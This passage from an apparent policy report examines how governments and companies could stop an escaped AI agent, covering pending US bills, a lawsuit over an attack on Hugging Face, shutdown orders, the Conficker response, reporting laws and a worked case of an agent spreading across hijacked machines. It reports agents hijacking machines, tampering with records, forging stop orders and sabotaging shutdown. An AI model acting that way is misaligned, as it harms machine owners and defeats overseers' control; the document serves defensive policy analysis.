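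The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may then be better, because Lieu will join the Democratic leadership when the party takes control of the House.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would regulate developers without creating a comparable shutdown power. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes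 for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state laws. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month. Neither bill is law. AI legislation in general has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

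### California's lawsuit

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made such an attack foreseeable. Whether the suit could help stop agents depends mainly on whether the state can get an injunction as well as money. California's frontier AI law would not help, because it provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. The state would have to rely on more general law, such as its unfair competition statute, which lets the attorney general seek both injunctions and civil penalties.

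An injunction could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better or to give someone on duty the power to end them. Unlike most botnet operators, OpenAI would appear in court and has strong reasons to obey. A lawsuit filed four months after an attack can only help prevent later ones, but if the state learned of an agent that was still running, it could ask for a temporary order within days. Under state law, it also might not have to prove the criminal intent that federal intrusion law requires.

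### Orders to infrastructure companies

Perez proposes emergency legislation to cover companies that existing AI laws leave out. The agency that oversees an AI system could order cloud providers, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools to interrupt specified activity, but only where necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users, and state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that a company has met them. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Anyone affected could have the order reviewed promptly.

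A government order triggered by danger would solve two problems with the existing routes. It would apply even if the agent had escaped by accident, and it would give hosts the legal cover that large providers often want before they suspend a customer. It would be most useful against an agent that runs its own model on rented machines, because the developer can't shut that agent down. It would help much less with an agent on a server that a clinic owns, because an internet provider can only disconnect the server.

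Perez also wants a plan in place before anyone deploys the agent, agreed to by every company whose help might be needed to stop it. That works for an ordinary business agent, but a runaway agent chooses its own machines, so the companies hosting it would never have agreed to its plan. Large cloud providers would need a general procedure for orders about agents they have never heard of.

The most obvious objection is that agencies can make mistakes. An agency under pressure might name the wrong account or mistake a company's own agents for the runaway one. Even if it identified the right target, its order could be too broad, such as one closing the public services through which the July agents passed commands. Perez also warns that giving more people the power to stop a system creates more opportunities to impersonate them. A runaway agent could send a cloud host a forged order to suspend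 the defenders' servers, so hosts would need to verify each order through a channel the agent could not reach.

Governments could also abuse this power. Many have shut down internet access during protests or elections, and "agentic activity" could cover a news service or campaign group that uses AI agents. Requiring written reasons would help, as the secrecy of the June directive shows. Expiry dates help less if the agency can keep renewing an order without outside approval. Requiring a judge to approve the first renewal would be a stronger check and would not delay the emergency response.

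Even if officials acted carefully, shutdown orders would still harm other customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act has raised concern about businesses that depend on a model the government might shut down. Under Perez's proposal, hospitals, banks and utilities would be able to provide a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. That would protect the public, but a small company that lost a week's work would still bear the loss, so the law should provide compensation for customers cut off by mistake. It should also require the agency to name the smallest thing the host can switch off, such as one virtual machine or one access key, and to explain why anything larger is necessary.

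## How organisations coordinate a shutdown

A host can suspend an agent's account, and a developer can cut off its model, without waiting for anyone else. But if the agent runs in several places, acting alone can make it harder to stop elsewhere. If a stolen password stops working, the agent may move to other machines or open new accounts. An owner who wipes a machine may destroy the evidence investigators need to find the next machine. Copies that nobody has found will keep running. Reid and colleagues warn more generally of failures between different organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

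Waiting can also allow harm to continue. Hugging Face was right to shut out the July agents before it knew whose they were, because they were still attacking it. The case for waiting is strongest when each copy carries its own model and none is doing much immediate harm. A hospital that finds an agent in its equipment should disconnect it at once and tell the other organisations afterwards.

### From confirmation to restart

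Whoever finds the agent first has to confirm that it is unauthorised, since a company's own agents or a security test can look much the same. They can isolate a machine without knowing whose agent is running on it, but to have the model cut off, they need to know whom to ask. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held evidence the other needed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

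The finder then has to notify the developer, the hosts and the owners, preferably by telephone if the agent may be reading email. In the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can help identify owners by subpoenaing an internet provider for the name of a customer whose system has a security vulnerability and relates to critical infrastructure. The power excludes home computers and household devices, and it lets CISA warn the owner but not access or alter the machine.

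A lead coordinator must also decide when everyone acts. Giving everyone the power to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, in which riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. The lead doesn't need legal authority over the machines, because each owner and host can agree to wait for the lead's signal. They should also agree on what would justify acting before the signal. The developer has a stake in how the incident is described, so it would do better as an adviser than as the lead.

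Before the shutdown signal, hosts should save copies of the machines they can pause, and the developer should preserve its records of the agent's calls. If the agent uses a hosted model, the developer should cut off the agent's access first to give owners time to clean up. If each copy of the agent carries its own model, hosts and owners need to isolate the machines at the same moment, while online services revoke the stolen passwords. Someone will probably act late, so the plan should include a second round.

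If the agent shows no activity after a shutdown, that is only weak evidence that the shutdown worked, because a copy may be dormant. Defenders have to search for the agent's files and keep watching for attempts to use the revoked passwords. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" and keeping them there until checks are complete. But owners can normally restart their own machines whenever they like, unless a contract or court order prevents it. None of the forty AI laws and policies Perez surveyed fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

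### The Conficker Working Group

The best precedent for voluntary coordination on this scale is the response to Conficker, a worm that started to spread in November 2008 among Windows computers that lacked a recent Microsoft patch. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block every name, because the worm's author needed to register only one. As with the Srizbi botnet, researchers had learned to calculate the names in advance.

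At first a small company, Support Intelligence, registered the domain names largely at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, reports that participants recognised this as unsustainable. On 3 February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, the FBI, security researchers and the registries that run endings such as .com and .org met in Atlanta. The registries agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. The group that formed to do this work eventually listed 30 member organisations. It pointed the names at sinkholes and stored the resulting data at Georgia Tech, which competing security companies accepted as neutral.

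Microsoft announced the group on 12 February. Four days later the author released a version of the worm that no longer depended entirely on domain names. Another version, released within weeks, was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, across more than 100 endings, most of them country codes. ICANN had to recruit the registries for those endings using whatever contact details it had, and one registry accused ICANN of making threats. The vast majority cooperated, but some wanted a court order first. Piscitello points out that when the list of names changes daily, waiting even one day for a court order can hinder the response.

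On 1 April the group blocked all the names and nothing happened. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" review for the Department of Homeland Security, reports that nearly all of the 15 members interviewed thought the group had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet. But nearly a million computers moved to the newer version, some of them after members failed to register two or three names in March (the review gives both figures). On 8 April the author used the worm's peer-to-peer connections to install other malware, which blocking domains could not prevent. Nobody established what the author had meant to do with the botnet, so it is hard to know how much damage the group averted.

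Members called the clean-up an "absolute failure", and at least five million computers were still infected when the review was written. Microsoft later described the fight as a partial win for the attackers, but also as the foundation for its action against Waledac and other botnets. Blocking the domains did leave the worm mostly idle. It would not idle an agent with its own model, so defenders would need to succeed at the clean-up, which the group found the hardest part.

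The group formed quickly because it relied on volunteers, but many of them had other full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends. One member said, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some feared the worm's author was reading it. Members also complained that the US government took information and gave little back. Its response team, US-CERT, joined the list only in mid-March.

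The review recommended a formal leadership team, specialised subgroups, agreed rules on data, a paid staff of two or three people, and an official channel for warning the government. Most of these modest proposals would suit an agent incident, but capacity is a harder problem. When the interviewer asked whether the security community could have handled two such worms at once, one member said "no chance". Another thought the Zeus botnet had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

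### Who can convene a response now

Several organisations could bring the necessary people together today, but few can order them to do anything.

| Body | What it does | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| National response teams | Receive reports, warn owners and coordinate repairs | Varies by country; CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure their own systems |
| FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams | Connects hundreds of response teams worldwide | Nobody |
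| Sector information-sharing centres | Pass warnings among banks, hospitals and other companies in one industry | Nobody |
| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Plans and shares information with companies and foreign partners | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets major AI developers share information about threats | Nobody |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in 2026 | Would collect and analyse reports of agent incidents | Members only, under its rules |

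The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which a government agency hosts, is probably the closest American equivalent to the Conficker group. Its AI playbook, published in January 2025, sets out what companies should report about an AI incident and what CISA may do with the information. Participation is voluntary, and the main legal protection for sharing comes from the 2015 information-sharing Act, which may soon lapse. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint advice on adopting agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026), but such advice doesn't establish a contact for organisations to call.

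European authorities have more power. Under the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, they can give large cloud hosts binding instructions on measures to prevent or remedy an incident. They can also order a host to warn customers about a significant threat. The directive's definition of an incident does not depend on anyone's intent, so these powers could apply to an agent that escaped by accident. But they were written for supervising a host's own security, and may not extend to acting against an agent on a customer's machine.

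SAFE is the only body in the table designed for agent incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed it in August 2026. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose any unauthorised access by an AI system to a third party's system, as well as some near misses. They would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and passwords it used. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", which avoids the main weakness of the criminal statutes.

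Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Under the draft, members would also be expected to tell customers within 72 hours about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Governments could take part only as observers. These rules would help companies learn from incidents, but four business days is too slow to stop a spreading agent. SAFE would be more useful during an attack if members sent it technical evidence immediately and it compared their reports automatically.

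An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, with the agent's harness as the flight recorder. Pilots who report to NASA can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but SAFE offers no such protection. Agents can tamper with the record, as some did in July. *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

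No American body is specifically responsible for leading a shutdown across companies. A 2025 proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require developers to notify a government agency, which would then help deal with the incident.

### What companies must report

Reporting laws could give a coordinator early warning, but most of them have high thresholds and send the information only to governments.

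| Law | Who reports, and what triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Must the affected owner be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, after a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | No |
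| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, after broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, after serious harm to people, property or critical infrastructure, among other things | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
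| NIS2 | Important companies, including cloud hosts, after an incident that could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National response team or regulator | Customers, where appropriate, if it is likely to affect their service |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure companies, after a substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | No |

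The American infrastructure law dates from 2022, but the duties it imposes depend on detailed rules. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the reporting thresholds are. GovAI reports that Californian officials said it did not meet theirs. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. In September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Such reports are useful, but because they are voluntary, a company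 can choose what to leave out.

None of the three AI laws requires the developer to tell the owner of a hijacked machine. A developer whose records list the machines could report the incident on time and still leave every owner uninformed. Data breach laws mostly don't help, because they put the duty on whoever held the data, who may be the owner who hasn't noticed the agent. A duty to make reasonable efforts to warn identifiable owners would be simple to add, and more useful for stopping an agent than a shorter deadline for telling the government.

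Agents built on openly published models are another gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that would cover these agents. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration of a worm that ran on models anyone can download and changed its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might learn of it from the news, and whoever released it would probably not report it.

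### Response plans for loss of control

Several research organisations have published plans for responding to an AI system that escapes human control. Gruetzemacher summarises two from RAND. A 2025 plan by Somani and colleagues concentrates on readiness and coordination between organisations, and one by Boudreaux and colleagues outlines the institutions a response would need. The Conficker group's hasty search for contacts showed that such preparation is worthwhile, but a plan cannot give an agency powers the legislature has not granted. In the US, coordinators following either plan would still need an owner's consent, a contractual right, a court order or a warrant for each machine.

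Gruetzemacher considers the plan by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the most specific of the earlier proposals. In that plan, Stix and colleagues (2025) classify incidents by severity and recommend limiting where organisations deploy an AI system, what tools it has and what permissions they give it. These limits are a good way to prevent an escape, and the organisation running the agent already has the authority to impose them. But an agent on a hijacked machine uses permissions that its developer never granted and cannot withdraw.

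Gruetzemacher's own plan, which covers authority in more detail, distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system actively resists control. For accidents it recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash. For a resisting system it recommends increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. An agent that escaped by accident may also resist being stopped, so officials might not know at first which approach to use.

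The plan states that circuit breakers can be deployed now with relatively little political difficulty. This is true of a cut-off that a cloud host installs on its own network, because the host's contracts normally allow it. But the plan also lists national circuit breakers, including a regulator's power to order emergency shutdowns across sectors, and Congress has not created that power. Cloud hosts also have no rules for AI agents comparable to the binding rules that determine when stock exchanges halt trading.

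Gruetzemacher says governments need "national security-level authorization frameworks" for the severe measures but does not say what these would contain. The plan does not cover how officials would detect and verify an incident, although any court reviewing a shutdown would start with that evidence. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it does not cover international coordination either. The plan is more useful as a guide to which powers legislators should consider than as a guide to using existing powers.

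### Proving that a stop request is genuine

Impostors could also abuse a procedure for stopping agents quickly. In 2021 hackers posing as police used forged emergency requests to obtain customer information from Apple and Meta. A runaway agent could forge a stop request in the same way, and a company could use one to take a competitor offline.

Digital signatures help a recipient confirm who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to add a code to the message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes the message, the check fails. Conficker's author used this technique so that infected computers would accept only the author's updates. Piscitello found that the people fighting Conficker, by contrast, did not consistently sign or encrypt sensitive information.

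A signature shows that the sender had the key, but not that they had the right to make the request. In the Conficker response, some contacts had no authority to act for their organisations. A host therefore needs to list in advance who may request or order each kind of action. Each request should state the account or machine, the legal basis and an expiry time, and include a unique number so that nobody can reuse an old request.

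The agent may also have stolen the key, so the host can call a telephone number it already holds and ask a second person to confirm the request. This might take several minutes, and the agent could spread in that time. A sensible compromise is to pause a single machine on a signed request, which the host can easily reverse, and to require the full check before deleting anything or suspending a whole account.

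Stop messages sent to the agent itself need the same protection. If any message containing the word "stop" could halt an agent, anyone able to email a hospital's scheduling agent could shut it down. A developer can build the program to stop only when it receives a command signed with the developer's key. The program should check the signature and shut down without passing the command to the model, which might misinterpret it or refuse to stop. Even then, an agent with full control of a hijacked machine might be able to remove the shutdown code.

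## A worked case: an agent on 600 machines in nine countries

This case is invented. At noon on a Tuesday, a US developer learns that its agent is running on 600 hijacked machines, 270 of them in twelve US court districts and 330 in eight other countries. The number of machines doubles every 48 hours. The agent escaped by accident, uses stolen passwords to get into new machines and is not endangering anyone's life. The developer wants to stop the agent and will help anyone who can.

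If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can probably stop the spread within an hour, and the remaining legal problems mostly concern clean-up. If each machine has its own copy of the model, the number of copies keeps growing while people look for the authority to act. Even a perfect clean-up in the US would then set the spread back by less than two days.

If nobody removes any copies, the number of machines after *t* hours is 600 × 2^(*t*/48). The agent spreads to about nine new machines in the first hour, and the total reaches 849 after one day and 1,200 after two.

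The doubling time is a guess, but some evidence suggests it is plausible. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a worm built on an open-weight model in 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. From a single starting point, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days, doubling on average every 40 hours or slightly less. The experimenters had given every machine a known weakness, so the worm might spread more slowly on real networks. On the other hand, it may have slowed towards the end of each trial as it ran out of targets.

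### If the model runs on the developer's servers

| Time | Who acts | Authority | What still runs | What is still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The developer refuses the agent's calls | Control of its own servers | The program on about 609 machines, with no new decisions from the model | The developer logging in to any of them |
| Hours 1–6 | The developer sends hosts and national response teams the addresses in its call records; hosts pause virtual machines | Hosts' contracts with their customers | Programs on machines that owners run themselves | Hosts letting the developer into a customer's machine |
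| Hours 6–24 | Owners disconnect their machines and save evidence; some ask the developer for help | Ownership, and written consent for the developer | Programs whose owners have not responded | The developer going beyond what an owner agreed to |
| Days 2–5 | The FBI seeks a warrant for the remaining US machines; other governments deal with their own | A warrant in the US; national law elsewhere | Mostly idle programs, and stolen passwords that still work | The FBI acting on foreign machines without those countries' consent |

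The developer's most important step is to refuse the program's calls to its model in the first hour. If a warrant then took five days, the program would still be on only about 609 machines, or fewer if hosts and owners had acted. This assumes that the program cannot spread without the model and has no key to another company's model. If it has one, it can keep hijacking about nine machines an hour until that company also refuses its calls. The developer would not see those calls, so it should warn other model providers at once.

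The developer could go beyond refusing and answer the program's next call with a command to shut down, because the program carries out whatever the developer's servers send back. The law on this is unsettled, and here the developer would be doing it in nine countries at once. Since the refusal has already stopped the spread, the developer would do better to wait for the owners.

Warning the owners could take days, but the developer could get help on the first day by giving its list of addresses to a non-profit security group such as the Shadowserver Foundation. During the November operation against the Gootloader malware, Shadowserver worked with internet providers and response teams to identify infected systems and notify victims, according to the Department of Justice.

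### If each machine has its own copy

Now suppose the agent installs an openly published model on every machine it hijacks. It then makes no calls to the developer, so the developer has no calls to refuse and no call records. Assume instead that the developer found the 600 machines because the copies report their progress on a public message board. Some copies may not report, so 600 is a minimum.

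| Time | Machines if nobody removes any | Who can act, and on what authority | What still runs | What is still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | 600 | The developer shares its list and a copy of the agent's program | Every copy | The developer logging in, even to pause a copy |
| Hour 6 | 654 | Hosts pause virtual machines under their contracts | Copies on owners' own hardware | Hosts letting the developer in |
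| Hour 24 | 849 | Owners who have received a warning disconnect and wipe their machines | Copies whose owners have not responded | Anyone else deleting files without consent or a court's authority |
| Hour 48 | 1,200 | A company with a civil court order has US providers block or suspend machines | Copies on machines that are merely offline, and most copies abroad | The company entering machines, unless the order clearly allows it |
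| Hour 120 | 3,394 | The FBI pauses or deletes US copies under a warrant; foreign police act under their own laws | Copies in countries that cannot or will not act | The FBI entering foreign machines without consent |

The count in the last row is 600 × 2^(120/48), or about 3,400. If 45% of the machines are still in the US, the FBI now has to deal with about 1,530, up from 270 when it began preparing its application. A list made on the first day would leave out more than four-fifths of them. Even if the FBI cleared every US machine that afternoon, about 1,870 copies would remain abroad, three times the original total across all nine countries.

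The agent is running on machines in twelve districts, so the case meets the five-district condition for a single warrant. Showing a suspected crime is harder, because the agent escaped by accident.

If the FBI gets its warrant, it could follow the example of an operation against Russian military intelligence. The Department of Justice reports that officials used the Moobot malware on hijacked routers to copy and delete malicious files, and reversibly blocked remote access to the routers. They also temporarily collected routing information, but not the content of messages, that would reveal attempts to undo their work. Similar monitoring would show whether other copies of the agent were trying to get back into cleaned machines.

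A stop message posted on the message board would reach copies in all nine countries within minutes, but its legality is unsettled and its effect is hard to predict. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Perez also cites an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Some of the 600 copies might obey the message, and others might warn the rest that somebody was trying to stop them.

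Defenders may be able to slow the spread without touching any hijacked machine. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine. If the invented agent did this, Hugging Face could refuse the downloads and use its logs to find newly hijacked machines. The agent could switch to copying the model directly, but hosts might notice such a large file moving between two ordinary machines.

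### How many copies defenders have to remove

Suppose somebody clears all 270 US machines at hour 0, which is better than any real operation could manage. That leaves 330. With the number doubling every 48 hours, the agent would be back on 600 machines by Thursday morning, after 48 × log₂(600/330), or about 41 hours.

To shrink the total, defenders have to keep removing copies faster than the agent adds them. The total grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, in one day. If defenders then remove a fraction *r* of the machines, the total falls only if 1.41 × (1 − *r*) is less than 1, so *r* must be more than about 29%. On the first day that means clearing about 250 of 849 machines. Removing fewer only slows the growth.

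If 180 of the original 600 machines were virtual machines at large cloud companies, those companies could remove 30% of the total by pausing them all at once, just over the daily quota of 29%. After that, they could pause only new machines that the agent hijacked on their networks. Most of the next day's quota would have to come from offices and homes, where owners are harder to reach, so defenders may struggle to maintain the rate even if they achieve it on the first day.

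American authorities could not shrink the total by themselves for long. Even if they cleared the 270 US machines and removed every new US copy the moment it appeared, the number abroad would still double every 87 hours (48 ÷ 0.55), assuming 55% of new copies are on foreign machines, as at the start. To stop that growth, the other eight countries would have to remove about 17% of the copies on their territory each day. That is much easier than removing 29%, so permanent control of the US machines would help a lot, but only if other countries also acted.

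### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures assume that the agent does not run out of targets, that cleaned machines stay clean and that every copy spreads equally well. They also assume that the 48-hour doubling time already accounts for copies that owners happen to remove, so the 29% must be in addition to those.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) generalizes this calculation. It models a population of *N* independent agents that changes in each period by *N*(*κq* − *μ*), where *q* is the chance that an agent's attempt to spread succeeds, *κ* is the average number of agents added by a successful attempt, and *μ* is the fraction of agents lost. The population shrinks only if *μ* is greater than *κq*. Defenders can therefore raise *μ* by removing more agents, or lower *q* by, for example, revoking stolen passwords.

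The result changes if the agents work together. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group is better at breaking into computers, and show that there can then be a critical population size, above which the population grows and below which it declines without any extra effort from defenders. If the threshold in the invented case were 400, clearing the US machines would be enough, because the remaining 330 would dwindle. If it were 200, they would recover. Collaboration could also make the five-day wait worse than the simple formula suggests, because the agents would spread faster as their numbers grew. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a forecast. Nobody knows where the threshold would be for a real agent, so it would be reckless to rely on the remaining copies dying out.

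The assumption that all copies are equal may be too pessimistic. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, only machines with a suitable processor ran the model, and weaker machines sent their queries to them. If the hypothetical agent worked the same way, defenders could stop many copies by isolating the powerful machines first. But the worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, so fixing the flaw that let the agent in might not keep it out of a cleaned machine.

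The doubling time matters more than any of these details.

| | Doubling every 48 hours | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|
| New machines in the first hour | About 9 | About 2–3 |
| Total after a five-day wait | About 3,400 | About 980 |
| Copies left if the FBI then clears every US machine | About 1,870 | About 540 |
| Time for 330 machines to grow back to 600 | 41 hours | 6 days |
| Share defenders must remove each day | More than 29% | More than 9% |

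If the number of copies doubled once a week, a warrant that arrived on the fifth day could still bring it below its starting level. Defenders would then have six days, rather than 41 hours, to persuade other countries to act before the agent regained its original numbers. Removing 9% of copies a day would mean finding fewer than 60 of the 600 machines on the first day, which a well-staffed team might manage mostly by telephone. Slowing the agent therefore makes existing legal procedures more useful.

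### Who may do what

The table below applies to a hijacked machine in the US, except in its last row. It assumes the owner has not yet agreed to let anyone else act. If the owner consents, the developer may also log in, delete files or change settings, within the limits of that consent. The table also assumes that the company has a civil court order, the police are FBI agents with a valid warrant, and the foreign police are from one of the other eight countries. "Permitted" includes acts that US trial courts have allowed but no appeals court has reviewed.

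| Act | Developer | Owner | Host | Court-authorised company | Police | Foreign police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the agent off from a hosted model | Permitted, on its own servers | Permitted, by blocking the traffic | Permitted, under its contract | Permitted, if the order covers the provider | Unsettled, if the provider refuses | Unsettled, if the provider refuses |
| Disconnect or suspend the machine from outside | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted, under its contract | Permitted, through the provider | Unsettled, if the provider refuses | Forbidden |
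| Leave a stop message for the agent to collect | Unsettled | Permitted | Unsettled | Permitted in the Citadel case, partly because of a Windows licence; otherwise unsettled | Permitted | Unsettled |
| Log in and pause the agent | Forbidden | Permitted | Unsettled | Unsettled | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Delete the agent's files | Forbidden | Permitted | Unsettled | Unsettled | Permitted | Forbidden |
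| Change the machine's passwords or settings | Forbidden | Permitted | Unsettled | Unsettled | Permitted for some settings; unsettled for passwords | Forbidden |
| Pause a copy on a machine in another country | Forbidden in most countries | Permitted | Permitted, on machines it runs | Forbidden in most countries | Forbidden without that country's consent | Permitted at home, if national law gives them the power |
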